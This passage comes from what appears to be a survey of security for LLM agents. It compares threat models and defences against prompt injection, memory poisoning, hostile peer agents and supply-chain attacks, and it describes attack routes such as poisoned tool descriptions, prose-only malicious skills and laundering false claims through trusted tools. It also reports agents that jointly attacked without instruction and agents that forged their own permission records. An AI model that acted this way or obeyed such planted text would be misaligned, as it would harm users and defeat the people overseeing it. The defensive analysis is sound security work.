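The result doesn't rule out what happened in July. Even if the 104 runs were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 35 of 1,200 agents. In addition, Zhang's agents read a short report of one peer's action, whereas the agents in the incident exchanged messages with many others. Zhang also ran teams of three agents with a shared message board and found that they usually checked one another's claims before acting on them, but three agents on a repair task may not behave like hundreds in a cyber evaluation.

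The incident undermines the assumption that a hostile peer has a hostile owner. All of the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had not asked for the attack. Any agent whose messages helped draw others into the attack was an adversarial peer, but checking who owned it would not have revealed a problem. A company that accepts messages only from its own agents and those of reputable suppliers protects itself against fraudsters, but not against agents that attack without their owner's instruction.

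The incident also weakens two assumptions that designers make about groups of agents. The first is that agents can communicate only through the channels in the design. OpenAI meant these agents to be isolated, so a list of their intended write channels would have contained no messages from peers. The second is that few peers will be bad at once. A company might have several agents check each payment and go with the majority, but about 58% of the agents in the incident joined the attack. Agents that run on the same model and face the same problem may go wrong together, so adding more of them may not help much.

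Ranking the outside attacker is misleading when a peer agent misbehaves without one. Such a peer would fall under Luo and colleagues' level C0, which is for failures without an adversary, even if it could send payment requests and edit shared notes. A designer can avoid this by grading the peer according to what it can write to. The company's document agent would then get the same grade whether someone had hijacked it or it had broken a rule on its own, because the payment agent would have to withstand the same messages in both cases.

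## What a defence's guarantee assumes about the attacker

A company can protect its purchasing assistant from malicious text by making the model better at refusing, or by limiting what the assistant can do once the model has obeyed. The two approaches give different kinds of guarantee, which assume different things about the attacker.

### Resistance and containment

A resistance claim, such as the 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public competition, is measured against a particular kind of attacker and holds only for attackers like the ones in the test.

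A containment guarantee assumes that the attacker already controls everything the model does. *The Stochastic Deputy* develops one for a service that keeps many hotels' records on a shared tool server. In the usual design, the agent specifies which hotel to look up, and the server checks that the user may see that hotel's records. If a manager responsible for ten hotels asks about one of them, a malicious email can make the agent look up another of the ten, and the server will return the records because the manager is allowed to see them.

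The paper tested this design by giving agents a plausible pretext for reading records outside the current task. The agents tried to read them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server answered all 26 requests, so the records went unread in the other 15 only because the agents didn't try.

The proposed solution removes the hotel from the tool's parameters and takes it from a signed credential that the agent can't alter. If E(p) is the set of hotels that user p may see, the goal is that

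Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), for t in E(p),

for every sequence of tool calls σ in the user's session. Like RobustRAG's certificate, this goal covers every possible attack. Success rates don't enter the argument because it makes no assumption about how the model behaves. If an attacker who controls the model completely can't cross the limit, evidence that taking control is difficult doesn't make the limit any stronger.

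The formal goal is weaker than the experiment suggests, though. It allows the agent to read any hotel in E(p), so the 26 reads would not violate it. Preventing those reads requires a credential that covers only the hotel the manager is working on.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, applies the same approach to payments. He examined three public software packages for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit). By default, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the arguments it contains. An agent allowed to change a payout account can therefore change it to the attacker's.

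The ScopeGate defence is ordinary software between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the tool is on an approved list, restricted arguments such as account numbers have approved values, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that stops the same payment from running twice. In a test based on business email fraud, two low-cost models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate denied every attempt without relying on the models to resist.

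The model's resistance to attack still matters for actions the rules permit. An attacker who controls the purchasing assistant could overpay an approved supplier up to the ceiling, as often as the model gave in. In a related benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic cites, twelve low-cost models attempted unauthorised actions in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. A company that changed to a cheaper model might therefore see more overpayments, but no increase in payments to unapproved accounts.

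### What containment still trusts

A containment guarantee relies on the components that enforce the limit instead of on the model. These components can also fail, and both papers report such failures in their own software. An early version of ScopeGate checked whether a payment was greater than the ceiling. A payment of NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", passed because every such comparison with NaN is false. In the hotel system, the code that read users' permissions accepted digits from other writing systems, so several group names that looked different to an administrator gave access to the same hotel.

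The limit also has to cover every route to the data. In 12 of 56 trials of *The Stochastic Deputy*'s design, agents got around the restricted tools by forging a record of their own permissions, which they could write to. A cryptographic signature on that record would prevent this. The consequences of a bypass depend on what enforces the limit. If the database enforces it, a query that avoids the approved route returns an error, but if separate software adds the restriction to each query, a query that avoids that software returns every hotel's data. The deployment whose performance the paper measured used separate software, because changing a production database needs more authority than many teams have.

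*Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists the components its defence trusts: the cluster's control software, the operating system's kernel, the policy engines, the gateway in front of the tools, and the identity provider. The defence doesn't trust the model, the agent's process, anything in the context window, or any code the agent writes. One example rule prevents agents from reducing a service to zero running copies. The cluster itself enforces this rule, so it holds even if an agent steals a password and bypasses the gateway. But the rule allows an agent to cut a busy service to one copy, which could be almost as damaging. The paper argues for the defence from its design and reports no measured attack rates.

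The rules must also come from somewhere the attacker can't write to. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation. This is easy to get wrong. If the purchasing assistant updates the supplier list from suppliers' emails, and the company uses that list as its record of approved accounts, an attacker can use one email both to get an account approved and to request payment to it.

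### CaMeL and FIDES

An approved list works for accounts that a company knows in advance, but many tasks need values that the agent can find only in untrusted text. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, are meant to make such values safe to use by controlling what they can influence.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence that trusts the user's request and settles the plan before the agent reads any outside data. If an employee asked the purchasing assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, CaMeL would settle the steps for paying it before the assistant read the invoice.

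1. A privileged model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the requested fields. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy.

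If the email contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, the agent does not follow it, because the program has no step for forwarding contracts and the model that wrote the program never receives the email. The design makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

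FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent keep planning as it works. It labels each piece of data for integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source) and confidentiality (who may see it). When the planning model reads something untrusted, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then block sensitive tools such as payments.

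On its own, this would make the purchasing assistant useless after its first email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass between tools without reading their contents. If the planning model needs information from a variable, it can query a separate, isolated model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

Both designs limit what a content author can make the agent do, but they don't check whether the data is true. If the policy lets the agent take the account number for a payment from an emailed invoice, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still pay a thief who sent a false invoice. Forbidding the agent to use account numbers from emails would prevent this, but the company would need another source for them.

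A tool that returns false data causes a similar problem. If the company labels its currency converter as trusted, a false exchange rate keeps that label in every calculation that uses it. The converter's publisher may have an even better opportunity to attack through the tool's description. CaMeL's privileged model needs the tool descriptions to write the program, so a poisoned description can reach the one model that the design keeps away from untrusted text.

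Labels can also be wrong. A company might mark its whole document index as internal and therefore trusted, forgetting that it automatically files suppliers' contracts there. The software would then enforce the policy correctly but treat those contracts as trusted.

Memory makes it harder to keep labels correct. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) says that defences of this type treat memory as trusted or leave it out of scope. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) argues that FIDES's labels are lost when the agent saves a summary of what it has read, so an untrusted document can become an unlabelled note that the agent uses in a later session.

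### Why a guaranteed rule can still let attacks through

AgentCap, an authorisation system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, shows how attacks can succeed even while a containment guarantee holds. The agent declares a purpose for each tool call, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a permit that expires within seconds. A gateway checks the permit before the tool runs. The policy can also mark certain arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted content.

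The researchers tested it on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions. The table shows attack success rates, each from one run of the full benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |

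The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o didn't break the guarantee, which is only that every tool call satisfies the policy. Some changed the agent's written answer, which never passes through the gateway. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or used a value from a field not labelled as untrusted. The policy had the same gaps for both models, so GPT-5.4's zeros may be partly due to the model's own resistance to the attacks.

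AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. Without any attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, and by 11.7 and 5.9 points respectively on InjecAgent.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers who know how a defence works can look for its weaknesses, and many defences had low reported attack success rates only because nobody had tested them against such attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence using automated optimisation, search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

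Those defences used special prompts, extra training or filters, so each depended on a model handling the attacker's text correctly. The results are strong evidence against trusting claims of resistance based on a fixed set of attacks. They provide much less evidence about containment, which doesn't depend on how a model handles that text.

Later work, such as the AttriGuard paper, has made adaptive tests more common. Mellafe Zuvic had a model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling the model each time why its last call had been denied. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied all of them. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

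ScopeGate applies a fixed rule that gives the same answer to the same call every time, so a test that produces 29 denials in a row is a search for bugs. If ScopeGate let calls through at random, those denials would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. ScopeGate's 48 prepared attacks were useful because they exposed one such bug, the NaN error. Once the developer has corrected an error like this, the same call can't succeed again, whereas training a model to refuse one malicious sentence may not stop a reworded version.

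Li and colleagues tested their memory defence, SAFE-Mem, with rewritten attacks aimed at individual parts of its design. For example, one added the account owner's signature to a malicious document, and another added a forged request to remember the document's contents. The most effective rewrite raised the attack's success rate by 8 to 20 percentage points against undefended agents, depending on the model, but by at most 1.4 points against SAFE-Mem. The rewrites followed fixed templates and nobody revised them after seeing them fail, so this test was much weaker than the one that defeated the twelve earlier defences.

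Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without a new write channel. Li and colleagues show this with A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for agreement among memories. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded against A-MemGuard 36.0% of the time when the attacker planted three paraphrased copies of a false claim, and 68.1% of the time with five, because the copies then formed the majority that the defence looks for. Against SAFE-Mem, the attack's success rate stayed between 5.6% and 7.5%.

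### Laundering a false claim through a trusted tool

Labelling data by its source can fail when a trusted component repeats something untrusted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) shows this with Nous, a memory system that stores the probability of each possible value of a fact. A claim from a reliable source changes these probabilities more than one from an unreliable source.

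An attacker can make a claim sound reliable. When Singh had a model estimate reliability from the wording, a false statement that began with "Confirmed" scored 0.96 out of 1, while hedged statements averaged 0.25. Nous therefore also gives each source a tier, which sets the highest reliability that any claim from that source can have:

reliability = min(tier of the source, reliability suggested by the wording).

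In the main demonstration, a coding assistant has correct information about which database a project uses, and the attacker tries to get it to accept the false claim that the project has moved to MongoDB. The model and prompt stay the same, and only the memory system or the attacker's route changes.

| Memory system | Route of the false claim | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every statement, with no source tiers | Web page | 100% |
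| Source tiers | Web page | 0% |
| Source tiers | Web content repeated by a trusted tool | 100% |
| Source tiers, with the claim's origin tracked | Web content repeated by a trusted tool | 0% |

When a trusted tool repeats the claim, the defence gives the claim the tool's tier instead of the web page's, and fails completely. Tracking the claim's origin restores the lower tier. The attacker is a content author in every row and never controls the tool, so a threat model that excludes compromised tools still allows this attack.

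The arithmetic explains why source tiers are so effective when the labels are right. Suppose a fact has two possible values. Under Nous's update rule, a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

r / (1 − r).

A claim with a reliability r of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, while one with an r of 0.2 divides them by four, so repeating a false claim at 0.2 makes the assistant less likely to believe it. This is consistent with a simulation in which 50 false claims at tier 0.2 never outweighed four trusted ones. Singh found that the protection holds for tiers up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. At 0.55, 50 claims multiply the odds by about 23,000, which would outweigh the factor of 6,561 from four trusted claims with a reliability of 0.9 each.

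The same arithmetic penalises honest sources. When a true correction came from a source at tier 0.3, the system counted it as evidence that the correction was false. Accuracy on questions with conflicting evidence fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest cases. A supplier that really had changed its bank account and announced this by email would have the same problem.

Singh's experiment was small and artificial, with hand-assigned tiers, synthetic claims, and a single code repository. He did not build a system that tracks claims through every trusted tool, which he considers the hard part. The final 0% therefore shows what tracking would achieve if it worked, but it doesn't measure how often a real tracker would lose a claim's origin.

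### Tracking origins through memory

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage to address one part of this problem, the agent's own memory. It signs each record to prove who wrote it and keeps a list of the earlier records it was derived from. When the agent summarises an untrusted document, the summary carries the agent's valid signature, but MemLineage can still trace it to the document.

Each record c has a risk label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A record written by the agent gets its label from its parents, the records the model had in view when it wrote c:

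label(c) = the highest label(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

MemLineage refuses a sensitive tool call if the memory that justifies it has an untrusted ancestor. The weight w estimates how much a parent influenced a new record. If no parent's weight is above the threshold τ, the new record counts as trusted.

The difficult part is estimating the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which reliably preserves the label but also marks records that the untrusted text barely influenced. A model can make finer judgements, but they may weaken over several summaries. Ouyang and Hou consider weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step:

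0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With τ at 0.3, a record keeps its untrusted label for four steps and becomes trusted at the fifth. An attacker who can get the agent to summarise its own summaries may therefore be able to remove the label without forging anything. The label also disappears if the agent saves a record without noting what it had read.

MemLineage has a strict setting that refuses any sensitive action based on a record with no parents. This protects against missing parents but also blocks ordinary reminders that the user saved directly.

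On three scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. These tests used fixed inputs in place of a live model, so they check the mechanism but don't estimate a success rate. In a live test with GPT-5.3-Codex, a poisoned document led the agent to send an unauthorised email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage.

Li and colleagues tested the same defence on a memory benchmark and got a very different result. With GPT-5.6-terra, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against MemLineage and 26.7% without any defence. The results differ mainly because their benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed the false memory, while MemLineage only blocks tool calls. If the purchasing assistant wrongly told an employee that the company had approved a supplier, MemLineage wouldn't intervene, even if the employee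 then made the payment by hand.

A stricter defence in their comparison, TMA-NM, withholds everything that comes from outside content. It reduced the attack success rate to 2.7%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate memory requests handled correctly from 75.9% to 9.6%. SAFE-Mem tries to avoid this by deciding separately for each use of a memory. For example, it can report that a quotation describes a supplier as approved, but it can't treat that statement as the company's own decision. With SAFE-Mem, the attack success rate was 2.6%, and 86.3% of legitimate requests were handled correctly. Li and colleagues designed both SAFE-Mem and the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

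SAFE-Mem's guarantee also concerns what authority a claim has, not whether the claim is true. A false claim on a web page is still available when someone asks what the page says. If a user is persuaded to tell the agent to remember the claim, it gains the user's authority.

### Six defences and four kinds of attacker

The remaining defence, AgentArmor (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *AGENTARMOR*, 2025), turns each run of an agent into a graph of which inputs influenced which tool calls, and checks the graph against security rules before a tool runs. The researchers report a 3% attack success rate on AgentDojo. They assume the attacker can write emails and web pages and knows which tools the agent has. They explicitly exclude compromised tools, including "a tool that lies about its output".

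The table compares the threat models of six defences. "Covered" means that the paper assumes the attacker may have this power, not that the defence always works. Direct writers here include those who can change the agent's memory as well as its retrieval store.

| Defence | Content author | Tool publisher | Direct writer | Hostile peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentArmor | Covered | Excluded | Unstated | Unstated |
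| AgentCap | Covered | Results covered, description and code unstated | Unstated | Messages covered |
| ScopeGate | Covered | Results covered, changes to tools excluded | Unstated | Messages covered |
| MemLineage | Covered if the text enters memory, otherwise excluded | Results covered if they enter memory, description and code unstated | Excluded | Covered if its messages enter memory |
| SAFE-Mem | Covered if the text enters memory | Results covered if they enter memory, description and code unstated | Excluded | Unstated |
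| *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | Covered | Covered | Unstated | Covered |

Every defence covers some content authors, but none explicitly covers a direct writer. Most entries for tool publishers cover only the results a tool returns, not its description or code. Only *Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes the attacker controls a whole tool server, and it has no measured results.

"Unstated" doesn't mean that the attack would work. ScopeGate checks account numbers against a list outside the agent, so it would deny a payment to an unapproved account regardless of where the request originated, even if it came from a falsified database entry. Defences that depend on source labels are less likely to cover attackers their authors didn't consider, because an attacker who can write directly to the data may be able to change the label along with the text. Signatures can help prevent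 this. In one of MemLineage's three scripted attacks, the system rejected records signed by an unregistered writer, although its threat model assumes that attackers can't insert raw records.

### AgentCap and the purchasing assistant

Suppose the company protects its purchasing assistant with AgentCap, using a policy like the researchers' bank example. That policy allows one transfer per permit and protects one argument, the recipient.

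In an email, a supplier asks the assistant to pay a new account. The account number appears only in the email, which the policy labels as untrusted, so AgentCap blocks the payment. The employee's request to reorder 400 bearings doesn't include an account number, so if the correct number appears only in the supplier's invoice, AgentCap blocks the legitimate payment too. The company needs a trusted source for supplier accounts, such as a field in its accounting system that only the finance department can change.

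The publisher of the currency converter returns a false exchange rate, so the assistant pays too much. The threat model covers tool results, but the payment goes through because this policy doesn't protect the amount. Protecting the amount would create a new problem, because an amount calculated from an exchange rate won't appear in the employee's request. AgentCap also controls only the agent's tool calls, not what the converter's code does on its own.

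An attacker with a stolen password changes the supplier's account number in the assistant's memory. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking through memory to future work, so the outcome depends on whether the company labels memory as trusted. If it does, the money goes to the attacker. If it doesn't, the assistant can't pay any supplier whose account number is recorded only in memory.

The supplier's agent then sends a message asking for payment to a new account. AgentCap refuses the payment for the same reason it refused the email. The supplier's agent also can't give the assistant authority to pay, because AgentCap accepts delegated permits only within a single session and only if they carry no more power than the original. But if the supplier's agent persuades the assistant to accept a price above last quarter's, the recipient is still correct, so the policy allows the payment. The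 employee's price limit needs a separate rule that compares the agreed price with a record the supplier can't change.

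## Why supply-chain attacks are often left out of scope

Only one of the six defences compared earlier assumes that an attacker may control a whole tool server. Researchers often exclude such attackers by placing supply-chain attacks out of scope. In ordinary software security, a supply-chain attack compromises a component before or during delivery, for example by adding malicious code to a library that many programs download. Papers about LLM agents use the term much less consistently, so excluding supply-chain attacks can rule out just an unlikely threat or any attack through much of what an agent reads every day.

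### What counts as the supply chain

For Errico and colleagues, a supply-chain attacker is anyone who controls or compromises an MCP server that users install, including a publisher who later turns a trusted server malicious. *MCPGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting flaws in MCP servers, also counts poisoned tool descriptions as supply-chain attacks. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, add attackers who compromise the repositories from which people download software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun go further and include poisoned model weights and document databases.

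Other papers study the same attackers under different names. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which automatically generates poisoned tool descriptions, treats MCP servers as untrusted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists compromised tools alongside malicious users and hostile content. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) does call malicious servers a supply-chain threat, but treats them as secondary because its main adversary controls content that reaches a benign tool.

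*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. It assumes that attackers can hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that tools return. It also assumes that the tools' own code is sound, and treats attacks that compromise that code as out of scope. An attack is therefore in scope if a stranger hides an instruction in a web page for the purchasing assistant to send out a contract. It is out of scope if the operator of the currency converter changes the converter's code to add the same instruction to an exchange rate, even though the model reads the same words.

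The table shows how six papers would classify the converter's operator after turning malicious.

| Paper | Name for this attacker | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Errico and colleagues | Supply-chain adversary | Yes |
| *MCP-ITP* | Untrusted server | Yes |
| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* | Compromised connector or tool | Yes |
| Bühler and colleagues | Malicious MCP server | Only if the attack affects system resources such as files |
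| Luo and colleagues | Supply-chain attacker | Named as a gap that no study covers |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Compromised tool implementation | No |

The classification can vary even within one paper. Luo and colleagues classify a malicious search tool as C3 and a compromised search service as C6, but treat a compromised index as out of scope, even if the agent receives the same false results in all three cases.

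*Nothing Breaks* (2026), which tests whether planted text can make coding agents weaken a project's cryptography, defines its adversary by what they can write. The adversary can put text in one channel the agent reads, whether by compromising an MCP server, poisoning a software library's documentation or gaining write access to a single file. Attackers who can run code on the host computer are out of scope. Readers can therefore tell which attacks the results cover without having to decide what belongs to the supply chain.

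### What the exclusion clauses say

Most exclusion clauses are only a sentence or two long, and they exclude very different things, as two papers by Metere (2026) show. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes rules for how far an agent's software should trust a skill. Its threat model includes malicious skills but excludes stolen signing keys. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* tests whether an agent's software detects when the agent's actions don't match its log. Its threat model lets the attacker control any text the software processes, but not the software itself.

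| What the clause excludes | Wording | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | "Training data poisoning" and "backdoors in model weights" | Luo and colleagues |
| Weights | "model weight poisoning, model extraction, or adversarial prefix optimization" | Deng and colleagues |
| Runtime and host | The adversary "may not compromise the host process, the trust root, the audit-log filesystem" | Metere, on logs |
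| Host | "an adversary with code execution on the host" | *Nothing Breaks* |
| Signing keys and runtime | An attacker "who has compromised the operator's signing key, the runtime binary" | Metere, on skills |
| Tool code | Compromise of "tool implementations", among other trusted parts | Aljumaily and colleagues |
| Index | "attacks on search engines themselves (such as compromising the index)" | Luo and colleagues |

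Some exclusions are hard to apply. Luo and colleagues exclude the attacks they list unless those attacks "act directly on the research pipeline". A compromised index supplies the pages that a research agent reads, so it arguably does act directly on the pipeline, which makes it unclear what the exclusion rules out.

A threat model can list a component as trusted and still cover attacks on it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put the model's weights and the indexing pipeline in the trusted computing base, but they also list attacks on both. They describe the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking. These statements are compatible if "trusted" means only that a failure would be serious. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, trust the weights in the sense that they leave attacks on them out of the analysis.

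One product can also have several supply chains. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, treats skills as untrusted but trusts the Python interpreter and the operating system. If the user turns on its graphical interface, it also trusts the interface's software dependencies. Its threat model therefore covers a malicious skill but not a malicious update to the interface, a difference readers would miss if the paper said only that supply-chain attacks were out of scope.

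### Every guarantee needs a trusted base

The most general argument for excluding supply-chain attacks is that every guarantee depends on some components behaving correctly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao guarantee that every tool call satisfies the configured policy, as long as the policy engine, the gateway and the cryptographic keys are sound. Someone who replaces the policy engine can approve any payment, so excluding that attacker only makes explicit a condition the guarantee already had.

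This argument justifies trusting the components that enforce a guarantee, but not every third-party component. The model is a third-party component in most companies' agents, and several designs do not require trusting it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) trusts a compiler, a software library and the runtime, but assumes that the cloud-hosted model may be cooperating fully with the attacker. *The Stochastic Deputy* argues that a security argument cannot rely on the model's correctness.

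People who leave supply-chain attacks out of scope can reply that these designs still depend on trusting some other component. *TraceGuard* (2026) treats the model it monitors as fully untrusted, but relies on a separate verifier whose integrity the company has to guarantee. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's authority to act came from, leaves most of the software around the model out of its trusted base. But the paper says this "does not remove these dependencies", since the defence still relies on the host to intercept tool calls and deliver genuine approvals.

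Some trust is therefore unavoidable, but how much depends on the guarantee. Suppose a company promises that its purchasing assistant will pay only approved accounts. The company has to trust the payment server's code, because that code moves the money. It doesn't have to trust the currency converter if the converter runs in a sandbox, because a false exchange rate can't add an account to the approved list. If the company also promises that the assistant won't overpay, the company has to trust the converter or get the rate from a second source. A clause that excludes all compromised tools excludes the sandboxed converter too, even though the company could keep its first promise if that converter were compromised.

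### Attackers who already run code

A malicious local server can read the company's contracts as soon as the assistant's software launches it, so its publisher doesn't need to get the model to send them. Researchers who study how models respond to malicious text can reasonably leave this attacker to malware specialists, because the attack doesn't depend on the model's response.

However, many tool publishers, including most operators of remote servers, can't run code on the user's machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* compares poisoned tool descriptions to software supply-chain attacks with an added "semantic layer", because the malicious component can persuade the model to misuse other tools. Even a publisher whose code runs locally may have to deceive the model if a sandbox keeps that code from accessing the contracts.

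One reply is to treat a publisher who can only write text as a content author and apply the existing defences against prompt injection. This works if the defences check text regardless of how it arrives, but many don't. *Nothing Breaks* points out that defences that separate instructions from retrieved data assume the attacker's text will arrive as data. Tool descriptions don't arrive that way, and neither does the instructions field that an MCP server can send when it first connects. A defence that marks every email as untrusted could therefore leave a malicious server's text unmarked.

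The argument is sound for unsandboxed code but weak for descriptions, results and remote servers. A threat model that relies on it should therefore exclude attacks based on whether the attacker can run code, as *Nothing Breaks* does, rather than on who supplied the component.

### Signing and dependency audits

Software companies already have ways to deal with supply-chain attacks. A digital signature shows who published a package and whether anyone has changed it since. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so auditors can check them against lists of known malicious or vulnerable packages. If these methods work, a paper on agents can leave supply-chain attacks out of scope, much as it leaves the strength of encryption to cryptographers.

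In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) object that these methods look for traces that an attack on an agent may not leave. A traditional attack puts malicious code in a dependency, a build or a finished program, but a poisoned tool description is ordinary language, and the MCP ecosystem provides no integrity check when servers distribute their descriptions. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about skills, which are mostly plain text files that scanners designed for source code don't analyse.

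A company can save every description it receives, so Krakauer and Schaad go too far when they add that a successful attack leaves no persistent trace to inspect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends recording each description's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the text does, and asking for approval again after any change. Judging whether the text is malicious is harder. A signature or a matching hash shows that the description is the one the publisher wrote, which doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Metere likewise argues that a signature on a skill shows that someone endorsed it at some point, not that it behaves as claimed.

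Supporters of exclusion can answer that vetting should improve but remain separate. SkillGate, for example, searches a skill for suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model, which decides whether they are malicious. On 1,650 skill files, of which about 150 were malicious, it caught 77% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. However, Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know that SkillGate is in use, so the 77% is little evidence of how well it would catch someone who rewrites a skill until it passes.

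Metere proposes that what an agent may do with a skill should depend on how the skill was vetted. The skill's signer gives it one of four verification levels before the agent starts. With an unverified skill, a person must approve every action that the software can't undo. A skill that a trusted reviewer has examined can take the irreversible actions in its declared list without approval each time. The two higher levels require testing and formal proof, though Metere describes formal proof as an aspiration. The paper outlines a test of the scheme but reports no results.

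Under a scheme like this, a team that builds a payment gate doesn't need to build a skill scanner. But the gate has to check whether anybody has vetted a skill, and it should allow less if nobody has. The usual exclusion clause requires neither. It rests on the assumption that somebody has solved the problem elsewhere, even when the relevant part of the agent is text that no existing audit covers.

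### Studying only what is new about agents

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, exclude "orthogonal traditional threats" to isolate vulnerabilities unique to agents. They assume nobody has tampered with the model's weights, and they leave out operating-system flaws and conventional malware. This is good experimental design, because if their malicious skills had also contained malware, a stolen password would not have shown that the wording of the skill had any effect.

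When many papers leave supply-chain attacks out of scope, these attacks may go largely unstudied. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security into a 28-cell grid by the part of the agent they concern and how quickly the attack takes effect. Some papers fitted more than one cell, giving 144 entries. Slow attacks on groups of agents, on the surrounding ecosystem (which includes the supply chain) and on governance cover 6 of the 28 cells but made up only 9 of the entries, or 6.3%. Chu found no published defence against slow attacks on the ecosystem. He did all the sorting himself, and there is no reason to expect papers to spread evenly over the grid, but the result fits Luo and colleagues' finding that none of their 34 studies covers C6.

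Authors can fairly reply that one paper can't study everything, and that the gap is a problem for the field. Chu's count gives this reply some support, since seven peer-reviewed papers had examined the security of MCP by April 2026. Leaving supply-chain attacks to other papers becomes a problem only when readers forget that they were excluded. A company that reads that a defence reduced attacks to 0% may not notice that the test left out its most exposed component.

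### Skills that contain no malicious code

The skills that Liu and colleagues wrote are a difficult case for anyone who excludes supply-chain attacks by name. Each skill contains only ordinary prose that presents a harmful action as a routine compliance requirement. To comply, the agent writes the harmful code itself and runs it with the user's permissions.

The researchers tested three kinds of agent software (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) with three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7) on 600 tasks. In the most vulnerable combination for each goal, the agent leaked all the targeted secrets 77.7% of the time and ran the attacker's chosen kind of command 67.3% of the time. Two security scanners detected up to 99.8% of skills that carried malicious content openly, but none of the first set of prose-only skills. After an automated process revised the prose-only skills to succeed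 more often, the scanners detected at most 33.3% of them.

These rates apply once the user has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it. A real attacker would first have to get people to download it. The 0% detection rate also comes from only two scanners, and a scanner that analyzes meaning might do better.

The usual arguments for exclusion don't apply to this attack. The attacker supplies no code and must deceive the model to achieve anything. A signature on the skill would be valid, and an audit of its dependencies would find nothing wrong. The attack also depends on an agent that writes and runs programs from written instructions, so it is one of the newest attacks agents face. Yet Liu and colleagues call it a supply-chain attack, so a threat model that excludes supply-chain attacks would leave it out.

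A defence can still cover a supply-chain attack by limiting what the agent's own code may reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, for example, includes code that the agent writes under an adversary's influence. Such a defence doesn't depend on whether the influence came from a skill, an email or a web page.

### The postmark-mcp package

The postmark-mcp case is much closer to a traditional supply-chain attack. The package was an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. After fifteen clean versions, an update made it send the attacker a blind copy of every message.

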